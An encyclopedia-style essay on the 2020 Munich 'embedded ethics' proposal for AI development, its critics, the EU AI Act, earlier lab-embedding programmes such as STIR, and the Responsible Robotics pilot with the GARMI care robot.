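# The 2020 embedded ethics proposal for AI development by McLennan and colleagues

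## What the authors proposed and why

Embedded ethics is the practice of having ethicists work within a technology development team throughout a project, so that they can discuss design choices with the engineers while those choices are still open. Eight authors, most of them at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), proposed it for artificial intelligence in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020), a three-page commentary that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published online on 31 July 2020. They wanted social and ethical questions to be considered throughout development "in a deeply integrated, collaborative and interdisciplinary way" (quoted in Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Ethics in Practice*).

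The authors came from the professions that the proposal meant to bring together. Stuart McLennan and Amelia Fiske worked in medical ethics, as did Alena Buyx, TUM's professor of ethics in medicine and health technologies. Ruth Müller, a professor of science and technology policy, came from science and technology studies (STS), a social science that studies how people make research and technology and how both shape society. Sami Haddadin directed the university's robotics school. The other authors were Jan Harder, Konstantin Ritt and Leo Anthony Celi, a physician from outside TUM. The Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) supported the work and paid for the group's pilot project, Responsible Robotics. Celi had separate funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Haddadin was both a co-author of the proposal and head of the school that was to host the pilot.

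Five of the eight authors, joined by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, gave a much fuller account in *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022). They make their case for medical AI in particular, but think the framework applies more widely.

The term "embedded ethics" also has other meanings. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, describe a Harvard teaching programme in which philosophers, who are advanced doctoral students or postdocs, join existing computer science courses and lead one or two sessions on an ethical problem raised by the course material. Fourteen courses took part in the pilot between spring 2017 and spring 2018. The term has also meant programming moral principles into an algorithm so that the machine applies them. In the Munich proposal, the ethicist attends the development team's meetings rather than teaching a syllabus or writing rules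 for the machine.

### The argument

The proposal starts from the large number of existing AI ethics guidelines. By 2019, Anna Jobin and two colleagues had found 84 documents in which public and private organisations set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. McLennan and colleagues cite that review and see the documents converging on principles much like the traditional ones of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm and be just. A developer can accept all of these and still not know what to build. For a team training a diagnostic model, justice might mean equal error rates across groups of patients or a price low enough for rural clinics.

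Why do such principles work tolerably well in medicine and badly here? McLennan and colleagues take their answer from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who argued in 2019 that AI development lacks four things:

- common aims, and duties of loyalty to the person served;
- a professional history with its own norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
- robust legal and professional accountability.

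A doctor applying the principle "do no harm" has a patient to serve, a tradition of argued cases to draw on, and a licence that can be revoked. Most software engineers have none of these. The Munich authors accept the critique but think it applies less strongly to medical AI, because a team there can adopt the goals and values of the medical community it is building for. That seems right for at least part of Mittelstadt's first two items. It does little to address the last, because a programmer at a firm that sells triage software still answers to the firm, even with an ethicist on the team.

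McLennan and colleagues write that developers come from many disciplines, few of which include systematic training in ethics, so each developer puts ethical principles into practice as he or she sees fit. They accept that university courses and corporate workshops help, but argue that full proficiency in applying these principles takes intensive study and that most developers can't realistically be expected to become experts in two fields. Few trained ethicists work in technology companies, and developers and ethicists are not used to talking to each other.

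The authors had made this point earlier in *Embedded Ethics Could Help Implement the Pipeline Model Framework*, a reply to another group's "pipeline model". That model sets out ethical questions for each stage of a medical machine-learning tool, from conception to use in the clinic, but its designers had not specified who should ask them. Fiske, Tigard and colleagues answered that ethicists who know the field should do so, together with the developers, at every step. They warned that without someone to guide those conversations, ethical concerns may give way to development or marketing.

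Hospitals and universities already have ethics committees, but McLennan and colleagues argue that these get involved too late. A committee typically sees a medical AI tool when its makers want to test it in a clinical trial, after they have finished significant parts of the development. McLennan and colleagues also point to an algorithm that affected millions of patients before researchers showed that it was racially biased. They conclude that ethicists should join at the beginning of development.

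### Early entry and the model flats

That conclusion reflects an older problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily, but nobody can predict well how it will affect people. Once the effects are clear, factories, habits and other products depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Willem and colleagues, from the same Munich group, cite Collingridge for the second half of the dilemma, noting that analysis after the fact often comes when the technology has already done harm.

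A technology is easier to change early in its development, which is a good reason for an ethicist to join at the start. But at that stage she can't foresee its eventual effects any better than anyone else. Under the Munich proposal she stays with the team, so she can learn from the prototype as it develops, when the team may still be able to act on what she learns. This eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, because some effects, such as the gradual replacement of human carers by machines, appear only when many people use a product and can't be observed in the laboratory.

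Buyx gave an example in the Technical University of Munich's *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development* (2020), a press interview from the month after the proposal was published. The university's centre for geriatronics (robotics for older people) in Garmisch-Partenkirchen was developing robot assistants to help people live independently in old age, and planned to build model flats where they could try living with a robot. One idea was to use an open layout with few doors or separate rooms, which would give the robots plenty of space to move. At a joint meeting with the engineers, someone pointed out that older residents are used to having private spaces and could find such a home upsetting. The engineers had not explicitly considered this.

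An objection is easier to act on when the team hears it early. Adding a bedroom wall to a drawing takes a few lines, but adding one after construction takes money and months, and by then the engineers may also have built a robot that was never required to open doors. Early on, the team can keep the rooms and require the robot to open doors, open up only the kitchen and living area, leaving the bedroom and bathroom as they are, or ask future residents which they would prefer.

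The case is weaker evidence for embedding ethicists. Buyx did not say who raised the point or whether the plans changed, and noticing that people like bedroom doors doesn't require training in moral philosophy. A geriatric nurse or any 80-year-old might have raised it first. The story supports involving someone early whose job is to think about the residents, which is much less than the full proposal.

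### How the arrangement should work

McLennan and colleagues' 2022 paper has nine points of guidance, which come to this:

1. Embedded ethicists anticipate, identify and address ethical issues that arise while a team develops medical AI.
2. They do so together with the team, in a continuing process that returns to issues as the work changes.
3. Ethicists and technical staff meet regularly, formally or informally.
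4. Ethicists make the theoretical frameworks they use explicit.
5. They explain and justify those frameworks, and the positions they reach, in terms of the project's goals.
6. The team settles its decision-making structure at the start.
7. It looks for ways to make the ethical analysis transparent within the limits of confidentiality and intellectual property.
8. Embedded ethicists need expertise in ethical analysis, skill in applied settings and a basic understanding of the technology and its clinical field.
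9. Participants get opportunities to acquire this knowledge before and during the project.

McLennan and colleagues define an "ethical issue" as any ethical uncertainty or disagreement about what to do or how to understand an ethical concept, whether the disagreement is within the team, in the literature or in wider society. The definition is deliberately broad and covers who will benefit from a device, biases in training data, the effects of a robot's physical form and the long-term replacement of human labour.

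McLennan and colleagues' "gold standard" is to have one or more ethicists as dedicated members of the development team. Their model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who had spent years inside a Harvard bioengineering institute. If a team can't afford this, ethicists who work elsewhere can regularly join development meetings, in person or online. The authors don't count it as embedded ethics if a team calls an ethicist only when it perceives a problem. This follows from their premises, since developers who cannot recognise an ethical issue cannot know when to call an ethicist. They also want a protocol at the outset that sets how often the exchanges happen, where, when and with whom, and periodic reviews of how the arrangement is working.

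McLennan and colleagues let an embedded ethicist use any defensible ethical theory, such as one based on consequences or duties, provided she says which she is using and why it suits the project. Her reports should ideally record the main issues, the theoretical position, the reasoning that led to a decision, and whatever the team still disagrees about or has left unresolved. She must respect trade secrets like any other team member, and the authors admit that this is in tension with the openness they want. They leave each project to work out how much it can publish.

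The guidance is vaguest on who makes decisions, which is also where it matters most. McLennan and colleagues sketch two options. One follows clinical ethics, where an adviser helps the doctor think but the doctor decides, so the lead developer would have the final say. The other spreads decisions more evenly across the team. They warn that under the first option, a powerful developer may decide without thinking the ethics through, or may use the ethicist's presence to shirk responsibility. They also mention the opposite fear, common in industry, that ethics will stall development. They recommend that teams develop a process for handling disagreements, but don't specify whether it should involve an appeal to someone outside the project, a written dissent or a right to delay a release, which would be very different things.

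Tigard (2025) has since written in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* that embedded ethics "isn't about oversight or regulation", and he recalls telling developers on early projects that the ethicists had come to help. This approach probably makes conversations franker, but it also means that an ethicist who disagrees with a lead developer can only try to persuade them.

### Does the argument favour an ethicist?

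If principles are too general, developers lack training and committees get involved late, then developers need help early. But it doesn't follow that an embedded ethicist would help them more than better training, outside review or law would. McLennan and colleagues compare embedding with these alternatives only briefly, mostly by pointing to the alternatives' shortcomings.

Perhaps no course will turn a programmer into an expert ethicist, but a programmer may only need to recognize when to consult one, just as engineers learn to notice when a contract needs a lawyer. If a few well-designed classes could teach developers to notice an ethical problem and ask about it, much of the case against on-call ethicists would also fail. Whether classes can do this is unknown. In the Harvard pilot, Grosz and colleagues found that over 80% of students in every course agreed the ethics sessions were interesting,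 which is encouraging but doesn't show how those students will design software later in their careers.

In *Embedding ethics into every step of emerging technologies*, a bidt blog post about the pilot, the Munich project team warns against thinking that one can simply hire ethicists and plant them in technical teams. The team says a project must embed "a keen sensitivity within developers themselves". If the goal is to change the developers, embedding an ethicist is an expensive way to teach them and only one of several, so it becomes more important to compare it with the others.

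The complaint about outside review is likewise that it comes too late. But a committee could meet earlier, or more than once, and raise questions about a design while it is still being planned. *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a page from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, describes a project whose team interviewed members of corporate and academic AI ethics committees and recommended reviews at several stages.

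I think, one might reply on the authors' behalf, that a committee sees only what the applicants write down.

The best reason to embed an ethicist in the development team is that someone who sits in the weekly meeting can catch questions that no engineer would have thought to put on a review form. This is plausible, but an embedded ethicist loses the distance of an outside reviewer, who does not share an office, a deadline or a list of publications with the people under review.

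In *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Bleher and Braun (2023) object that the approach brings ethical theory into a project only through the ethicist and gives no criteria for her judgements. Two ethicists could therefore treat structurally similar cases quite differently. An ethicist could also steer a team towards her own views, or a company bent on profit could ignore her. Points four and five of the guidance partly address this, since others can challenge a stated justification, but they provide no way to choose between competing justifications. Bleher and Braun note that the 2020 commentary left open how to judge whether embedded ethicists have done a good job, and proposed developing measures of quality.

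In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) compare embedded ethics with two rival methods. Ethical technology assessment works through a checklist of nine ethical domains, and value-sensitive design builds on the values of the people a technology affects. They report that no method has emerged as the preferred one. They think embedded ethics is good at bringing ethicists and designers together but does not guarantee that future users have a say. In the case of the model flats, this means the 80-year-old might not have a say.

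McLennan and colleagues call embedded ethics one step among many and expect it to work alongside training, codes of conduct and law, so nobody has to choose between them. Buyx similarly said in 2020 that embedded ethics alone would not make AI ethical, and that this would ultimately take laws, codes and possibly state incentives. This is a fair answer to such comparisons as far as it goes, but it reduces the claim from the best way to help developers to a useful addition, whose benefits must justify its cost. According to the bidt post, fully incorporating experts is costly, and some projects may have to settle for lighter forms, such as external consultations. Embedded ethics still has one advantage over law, because a team can appoint an ethicist next month without waiting for a parliament to act.

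### What the EU AI Act has changed

That advantage mattered more in January 2022, when McLennan and colleagues wrote that medicine had little specific regulation for AI and offered embedded ethics partly as a way to fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal then. It became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

On paper, the Act now covers a good part of what the authors found lacking. Under Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of a high-risk AI system must manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups. This is close to the Munich authors' demand for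 continuous attention from the design stage on, but Article 9 does not require providers to employ an ethicist. Article 95 leaves ethical guidelines, diverse development teams and stakeholder participation to voluntary codes of conduct.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the first technical standards for high-risk systems appeared late, in October 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing, writing in May 2026 on the provisional deal, expected the great majority of AI medical devices to count as high-risk and fall under the 2028 date. It added that a pending revision of the EU's device rules could limit how far the Act applies to them.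 Care robots may be treated differently, because the same deal, according to the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, spares makers of machinery a double assessment under the Act and their existing safety rules. Much may therefore depend on whether a given robot is legally a medical device or a machine.

Under Recital 25, the Act also does not apply to product-oriented research and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A firm that plans to sell its robot still has reason to start early, because it will later have to show that its process was sound. A university group that is still deciding where to put the walls of a flat has no such duty, and even if the robot were on sale, Article 9 would hardly cover the floor plan.

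## Earlier laboratory placements and what they found

The AI Act does not regulate early university research, but American lawmakers once tried to influence such research through its funding. In 2003, Congress required the national nanotechnology programme to integrate work on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with the technical research. In *Mapping the Integrative Field*, Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues (2015) describe how this law helped bring social researchers into laboratories, and identify comparable policies in Europe and Canada. By 2020, embedded researchers (ethicists, social scientists or legal scholars who work inside a technical team) had years of experience in nanotechnology and synthetic biology, but much less in AI.

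### What the Munich authors borrowed

McLennan and colleagues say they borrow from two established practices, clinical ethics advice and research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of science. ELSI research began when the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for it. In *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, Greenbaum (2026) lists its early concerns as genetic testing, privacy, discrimination, informed consent and eugenic misuse. From 1994 the European Union funded similar work under the name ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications".

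Fisher and colleagues describe the Human Genome Project's ethics programme as parallel research, which ran alongside the science but had little influence on it. McLennan and colleagues proposed keeping its subject matter but moving the researcher into the development team.

*We have never been ELSI researchers*, a 2014 reply to scholars who wanted to move on to "post-ELSI" collaboration, calls their account of the previous two decades of ELSI research misleading. It also warns that a one-sided focus on collaboration can hide questions of power, and concludes that collaborators on the inside need independent outside scrutiny. This is a good argument against treating embedding as the successor to ELSI research. The older model also still has advocates in AI. According to Nerlich (2025), in *Participation at the core*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposed in a letter to *Science* that AI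 should adopt the ELSI framework, with community engagement at its centre.

Clinical ethics advisers help hospital staff reason through hard decisions, such as whether to continue life support. McLennan and colleagues kept the adviser's closeness to the work and, as one option, the purely advisory role. They changed the timing, since a hospital consultation usually starts only when somebody asks for one. The analogy is also weaker because a doctor and an adviser can usually ask the patient or the family what they want, while a team designing a care robot is mostly deciding for people it has never met.

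The closest precedent is Jeantine Lunshof's "collaborative ethics" at Harvard's Wyss Institute. Lunshof went to regular laboratory meetings, co-authored papers with the scientists and helped draft research protocols. McLennan and colleagues treat her full membership of the team as the gold standard, though they also accept visiting ethicists. They call her placement successful, but as evidence they list what she did, without identifying a decision that the laboratory would have made differently without her. Co-authorship also leaves an ethicist with less distance from the work than an outside reviewer has.

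### Two differences from responsible innovation

McLennan and colleagues say their aims closely resemble those of responsible research and innovation (RRI), a mainly European policy framework for steering research towards socially desirable ends. *Consolidating RRI and Open Science* dates RRI's emergence as a policy concept to 2011, and *Precaution, Responsible Innovation and Beyond* describes how the EU dropped the ELSA label in favour of RRI. Both approaches aim to consider a technology's effects broadly and early, with the people it will affect, but McLennan and colleagues name two differences between them.

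One difference from responsible research and innovation (RRI) is that embedded ethics does not try to govern development. A widely cited account gives RRI four dimensions (anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness), and McLennan and colleagues read each of them as a way to improve governance. They think developers will talk openly with an ethicist only if she gives up that ambition. The difference has since become less clear. In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) list their approach among several that share a commitment to governing science and technology "from within", and four of the 2020 proposal's authors or later collaborators (Müller, Buyx, Haddadin and Tigard) co-wrote that paper. The remaining difference is that the ethicist has no authority over the team.

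The other difference is that McLennan and colleagues want to keep ethics separate from any effort to make a product acceptable or saleable. One popular definition of RRI, by contrast, has innovators and society respond to each other with a view to the acceptability of the process "and its marketable products". McLennan and colleagues argue that combining ethics with such efforts invites ethics washing, the use of visible ethics work to look responsible without changing what gets built. They add that an ethicist shouldn't assume that technology is the best answer to a social need. Keeping ethics separate from the market is the more important of the two differences, and the harder to maintain, because they also expect companies to pay for embedded ethicists once these have shown their value to "the bottom line".

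### How STIR works

Of the earlier programmes, socio-technical integration research (STIR) has the most systematic results, but McLennan and colleagues don't list it among their influences. Breuer and colleagues later discussed the two approaches together. Erik Fisher developed STIR's method during a 33-month stay with an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, then ran it as a coordinated project from Arizona State University. The project placed social scientists and humanists in laboratories, ideally for 12 weeks each.

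The visitor watches experiments, attends meetings and interviews the researchers. At regular sessions, the two work through a decision protocol, a sheet of paper divided into quarters. Stavrianakis, in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, gives the definitions that Fisher taught to participants:

- **Opportunity:** a situation in which someone needs to make a decision.
- **Considerations:** whatever bears on that decision.
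- **Alternatives:** the available courses of action.
- **Outcomes:** the alternative chosen, in light of the considerations.

Fisher's standard example began with a doctoral researcher who called a material "messy". The laboratory's director had specified only that material. Fisher asked what was wrong with it, what else the researcher might use and what the advantages of each option were. After a few weeks of these conversations, in which Fisher never told him what to do, the researcher switched to a material that worked better in the experiment and was better for the environment. The change also opened a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

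The theory behind this is called midstream modulation. Funding decisions lie upstream of research and regulation lies downstream. In between, researchers make many small choices, and changing how they make them can gradually redirect the work. Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein (2020), in *From Affect to Action*, distinguish three stages. In de facto modulation, social and ethical factors already shape a choice without anyone remarking on them. Modulation becomes reflexive when researchers notice those factors, and deliberate when they change what they do as a result. In the example, the messiness had presumably bothered the researcher for some time, and the conversations led him to decide to act on his irritation.

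### Thirty studies in 13 countries

The project grew from 20 planned studies to 30, in 13 countries. Fisher reported to the US National Science Foundation that 93% of the studies found that researchers came to see their work differently, 83% documented more deliberation on values, and 66% documented practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. Some adjustments made the science more efficient, including one that cut nearly 15 hours from a laboratory's treatment process.

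The embedded scholars were free to depart from the protocol, and several did. Fisher gives the results mostly as percentages, from which one can work back to the number of studies:

| Use of the protocol to structure the collaboration | Studies | Studies recording practical adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The gap is similar but smaller for deliberation. Of the 22 studies that used the protocol, 21 recorded deliberation, compared with four of the eight that did not use the protocol.

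The gap between studies that used the protocol at all and those that never did is far too large to attribute to chance. If the 20 studies with adjustments had been distributed at random among the 30, the probability that none of the eight non-users would be among them is less than one in 100,000. But the difference between frequent and infrequent use depends on two studies, and chance alone would put both in the infrequent group about a quarter of the time. The figures therefore give little reason to think that frequent use works better than occasional use.

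They also do not establish that the protocol caused the adjustments, because nobody assigned it at random. The embedded scholars chose whether to use it, and the laboratory researchers chose whether to act on what came up. A scholar whose hosts were curious and had time to talk would have found it easy to complete a worksheet with them, and such hosts are also more likely to try something new. A scholar whose hosts were busy or suspicious might have given up on both the protocol and changing anything in the laboratory.

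The measurement is also a problem, because the scholars who ran the collaborations reported the results and knew the hoped-for result. Stavrianakis, who was one of them, recalls Fisher describing a shared goal of giving "the lie" to the idea that social scientists slow research down. The protocol also has a box for outcomes, and someone who fills it in every week will have a written record of small changes that a colleague without the sheet could easily miss. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in note-taking. Random assignment, with someone else judging the outcomes, would have helped with both problems.

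### What counted as a change

The percentages also don't show what the adjustments were. Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes two of the STIR studies in enough detail to give an idea. He spent 12 weeks in a biotechnology department in Delft and 12 in a life sciences school in Tempe, Arizona, for eight to 12 hours a week. He worked closely with four doctoral students, while four others served as controls and gave interviews only at the start and end. He reports no before-and-after comparison between the two groups, which limits what the controls add.

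Schuurbiers's clearest case of changed behaviour concerns lab coats. He noticed that students wore two pairs of gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical, then opened cupboards without taking the outer pair off. He mentioned this at a laboratory meeting, and a heated argument about safety rules followed. A few days later he heard that several people had started wearing their lab coats again. One of them had been leaving his coat clean and ironed on a chair, partly because wearing it would "raise some eyebrows", even though drops of a hazardous dye were landing on his clothes.

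This is an improvement that the existing rules had failed to bring about. But an outsider's talk at a group meeting prompted it, and that talk could have been given without a protocol or a 12-week placement. The improvement also protected the researchers themselves. Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people pursue their existing goals more effectively. In second-order learning, they would question the goals and assumptions behind their work.

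Schuurbiers found some of that too. A student in Delft had to choose whether to put a human or a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but admitted to Schuurbiers that he had a moral reservation about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. The two went on to discuss public concern and different ethical theories. The student had already settled on the mouse gene, so the conversation revealed a reason for his choice but did not change it.

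When Schuurbiers (whom Stavrianakis calls only Daan) presented the case at a project workshop in 2010, Fisher doubted that it counted as a result. He asked whether the concern had stuck with anyone or come up again later, and said that consequences would be a surefire way to make him care. Fisher had a point, because thoughtful remarks are easy to produce and a programme that counts every one as a success can't fail. Schuurbiers had a point too, because counting only changes in laboratory practice would include a shorter procedure but leave out a new doubt about the purpose of the research. He thought that the two kinds of learning were linked, because students became willing to discuss larger questions once they had found him useful for the smaller ones.

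### Fixed questions or a free hand

In STIR, the embedded researcher asks the same four questions about every decision and leaves the answers to the scientist. The Munich proposal, by contrast, prescribes no method of analysis, but its nine points of guidance require the ethicist to say which theory she is using and to defend the position she reaches.

An episode from Stavrianakis's placement in Basel shows what this difference could mean. Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher, was working on a cheaper way to make an antibiotic against resistant infections. Few drug companies were investing in antibiotics. When Stavrianakis reached the "alternatives" box, Giovanni suggested looking for pharmaceutical partners or going to a cosmetics company, since the drug also worked against acne. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later, Giovanni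 said that a large pharmaceutical firm had hired him.

The protocol had captured the decision accurately, but it did not require anyone to ask whether the new plan was a good one. An ethicist following the Munich guidance would have had to ask, and might have pointed out that selling an antibiotic widely for acne could breed the resistance it was meant to overcome. This freedom leads to the inconsistency between ethicists that Bleher and Braun objected to. With STIR, a reader can at least check whether the scholar used the protocol and compare one laboratory with another. If ten embedded ethicists each choose their own method, it is very hard to tell what worked. McLennan and colleagues partly recognise this, since they call for clear standards of practice and for case studies. An embedded ethicist could still use the protocol's four boxes and add a fifth for her own view.

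Fisher and colleagues offer a way to place such approaches. Their map asks whether embedded researchers bring new values or serve the laboratory's existing ones, and whether they bring new expertise or draw out abilities that the scientists already have. This yields four modes, each with its characteristic danger:

| Mode | What the embedded researcher does | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
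| Reform | Brings new values and new expertise | Human Practices, in synthetic biology | The laboratory ejects the researcher |
| Augment | Brings new expertise to serve existing goals | Bioethics consultancy | Scientists leave ethics to the specialist |
| Problematize | Raises new values through the scientists' own reflection | STIR | Scientists resist |
| Facilitate | Helps scientists use their own skills for their own goals | The Toolbox Project's workshops on communication | The project co-opts the researcher |

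The map is older than the Munich proposal, which would fall mostly under "augment" because it starts from the premise that developers lack an expertise that ethicists have. The danger that comes with this mode is serious for a group that also wants developers to become more sensitive to ethics themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a researcher in this position should borrow from the opposite mode, which here means asking questions, as STIR does, before offering answers.

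### Guests in the laboratory

Other embedded scholars were much less satisfied than the STIR figures suggest. Viseu, who worked in nanotechnology, objected in 2015 that laboratories gave people like her the job of caring about a technology without a meaningful part in the research, which devalued their expertise. Smolka and colleagues use her phrase "affective costs" for the strain of standing between two roles, the critic whom scientists see as a naysayer and the helper who goes along with everything. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, who ran Human Practices in and around two synthetic biology laboratories, had hoped that biologists, ethicists and anthropologists would define problems together. Breuer and colleagues cite their 2012 account as an example of scientists' lack of interest, and also describe a more general pattern of "subordination-service", in which embedded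 researchers are pressured to produce text for grants and to help bring the technology to market.

Stavrianakis, who had worked with Rabinow and Bennett, made a related complaint about STIR. After filling in its protocol more than a hundred times, he concluded that he had helped scientists observe themselves but had no place for his own questions. Schuurbiers, who was far happier with the method, also wrote that an embedded scholar is a guest and can't let criticism disrupt good relations with the hosts. He added that the ethicist has no "jurisdiction" in a strong disagreement.

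These accounts are compatible with STIR's results. A laboratory can change a material or a procedure after talking to a visitor and still give the visitor no say in what the research is for. The accounts come from people with a grievance, and a scholar whose placement went smoothly has less reason to write about it. But the STIR reports have the opposite bias, and Schuurbiers's remark about guests is hard to dismiss because it runs against his own favourable findings. The remark applies equally to the Munich group's ethicist, who can also only persuade.

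Some scholars reply that the two sides needn't want the same thing. Breuer and colleagues point to the anthropologist Jörg Niewöhner's idea of "co-laboration", in which people share the work without agreeing on its goal and take new perspectives back to their own fields. Smolka and colleagues argue that moments of discomfort can be useful because they alert collaborators to assumptions they don't share. This is persuasive as advice to a frustrated anthropologist, who can learn a good deal from a failed collaboration and publish the findings. It helps less when the placement is meant to make a robot safer, because an ethicist who believes the robot will harm its users needs the engineers to change it, however much both sides learn from disagreeing.

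AI developers have mostly not drawn on this history. Breuer and colleagues cite *Missed Opportunities for AI Governance*, a 2024 paper by Maximilian Braun and Ruth Müller of the Munich group, for the observation that the AI field has mainly relied on self-regulation, often through lists of principles, despite decades of experience with ELSI research, RRI and laboratory placements elsewhere. An AI team could easily adopt two things from the earlier programmes: a standing set of questions to ask about each design decision, and a reviewer with no stake in the project. Influencing a large project is harder. In the Human Brain Project, a large European programme in neuroscience and computing, members of the ethics and society team reported difficulty winning the technical researchers' trust and finding any mechanism to change the project's direction.

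## What the Munich projects report

The Munich group's pilot, Responsible Robotics, had an easier task than the ethics team of the Human Brain Project. It ran from 2020 to 2024 within a single robotics programme, at a university that encouraged such collaboration. The fullest account of it comes from Breuer and colleagues, 11 researchers from the project.

### The pilot and its host

The host was the Geriatronics Initiative, whose research centre had planned the model flats. It had 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in engineering and computer science under six principal investigators. Their flagship was GARMI, a humanoid service robot on which they developed emergency assistance, diagnostics, telemedicine and rehabilitation for older people.

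The pilot went well beyond McLennan and colleagues' gold standard. Four academic groups (in science and technology policy, medical ethics, robotics and public law) each provided one or two junior researchers to do the daily work. Two roboticists from the host were full members of the team, paid from the pilot's grant, and helped the others deal with the host's engineers. The researchers met every week, and the entire team met every quarter. They also attended the host's planning and progress meetings, where they presented their research and joined the discussion.

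The bidt paid the four groups separately and in equal shares, so none of them depended on the host or on another discipline for money. This removed one of the pressures that earlier embedded scholars had complained about. But the separation was incomplete, because Haddadin, who headed the host institute, co-wrote the account of how well the collaboration had worked.

The team joined two years after the host programme began, and so missed its formative stage. Breuer and colleagues see some advantage in this, because the engineers were building GARMI's first prototype, which gave the team something concrete to discuss while the design could still change. That may be the best time to join, but it means the pilot did not test the group's proposal that ethicists take part from the first day. By 2020 the engineers had already settled on a humanoid robot as a way to help older people, and McLennan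 and colleagues had wanted ethicists to question that kind of assumption.

Much of the early work was getting to know each other. For example, the team taught a four-day project week for 20 students and planned joint papers while the students did group work. Breuer and colleagues admit that these small collaborations did not significantly change how anyone did research, but credit them with building the trust that later work needed.

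### Nurses and "acceptance"

Most people on both sides knew little about nursing. For *How Engineers' Imaginaries of Healthcare Shape Design and User Engagement* (2023), members of the pilot team interviewed 18 of the host's engineers about how they pictured healthcare, and examined how those pictures shaped the robots. Some engineers consulted healthcare experts, and some gained first-hand experience, for instance through an internship in a nursing home. But most of the programme's contact with care workers was meant to get them to accept the robot.

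In sessions with a local care provider and at a nursing school, the engineers showed informational videos, stressed that there was nothing to fear, taught participants to operate a robot arm in a simulated remote examination, and asked for feedback. The embedded social scientists objected that this format gave nurses a passive role and limited what the engineers could learn from them. This is a good objection, because a nurse who spends the session being reassured that a robot is safe has little chance to explain why it wouldn't help on a night shift.

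The fear may also have been smaller than the engineers assumed. In TUM's press release about the pilot, *Robotics in nursing care*, Breuer reports that nursing students tended to see robots as a chance to hand over burdensome documentation. Willem and colleagues report that nursing students in focus groups also suggested uses for the robots that the research team had not thought of.

The social scientists responded to the problem by holding a workshop where three roboticists and three nursing experts used Lego bricks to imagine the future of healthcare robotics. The bricks were meant to draw both groups out of their professional habits and shift the conversation from design details to the values behind them. Willem and colleagues appear to describe the same event. In their account, participants built a care robot together and then agreed on a framework for responsible research, which included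 early attention to ethics and values such as compassion and autonomy. They say that the framework helped reorient the project's work. Breuer and colleagues claim only that such modest events "planted seeds" for greater openness among the roboticists, which is more plausible given that the workshop had six participants.

*Toward caring imaginaries in healthcare robotics*, a 2026 conference abstract by Breuer and Müller, reports that German policymakers and engineers largely agree in seeing robots as "assistive" technology that will relieve care workers. Nursing professionals are more critical, and their views remain largely excluded from decisions.

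### From responsibility to a data recorder

The pilot's clearest effect on a design came from a joint study of how to build GARMI more responsibly. The team's earlier work had treated responsibility as a philosophical concept. In discussions about the study, the legal scholars raised the more immediate question of who is accountable if a humanoid robot hurts someone. Answering it requires reconstructing what happened from stored data, so the engineers proposed a data recorder.

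The social scientists then ran focus groups with stakeholders, which led the team to see accountability as a relationship between people, including programmers, nurses, older users and accident investigators. On this view, all of them need to understand the record, so the team added a display that turns the recorded data into a visual reconstruction for people without technical training.

Suppose a patient falls during a rehabilitation exercise with the robot. If only raw data were available, the nurse would have to rely on an engineer's interpretation of the robot's movements. A replay would let her see for herself whether the arm moved before or after the patient lost balance.

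In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (2023), Skerlj, Braun and colleagues derived four technical requirements for the recorder from the social, ethical and legal work, and implemented them. They say the recorder also helps to meet the EU's rules on medical devices and data protection. Privacy is a difficulty, because an investigator will usually want more data than a resident would like to have on file. Braun says in the press release that the team records all interactions with the robot, while Breuer and colleagues say that the design minimises the data it stores. These statements can both be true if the recorder keeps only a little about each interaction.

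GARMI might well have got a recorder without embedded researchers, since engineers outside the Munich group have independently proposed "black box" recorders for service robots, modelled on flight recorders and meant to clarify who was responsible for an incident. Embedding is more likely to have contributed the display for non-experts. Breuer and colleagues credit the focus groups for it, whereas the abstract of the 2023 paper credits interviews and ethnographic fieldwork and does not mention focus groups, though it may have left them out for brevity. Breuer and colleagues report no test of whether nurses or residents could understand the display.

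In the focus groups with members of the public, the researchers had prepared everyday scenarios based on the laboratory's current work, but participants kept moving on to artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and robots that replace human nurses entirely. This was more of a setback for the roboticists, who wanted advice on GARMI's design, than for the social scientists, who considered it a finding about how media stories shape such discussions. Breuer and colleagues regard all of these topics as outside the study's scope. That is reasonable for superintelligence, but the replacement of nurses is relevant to a care robot, and McLennan and colleagues had themselves counted the replacement of human labour as an ethical issue.

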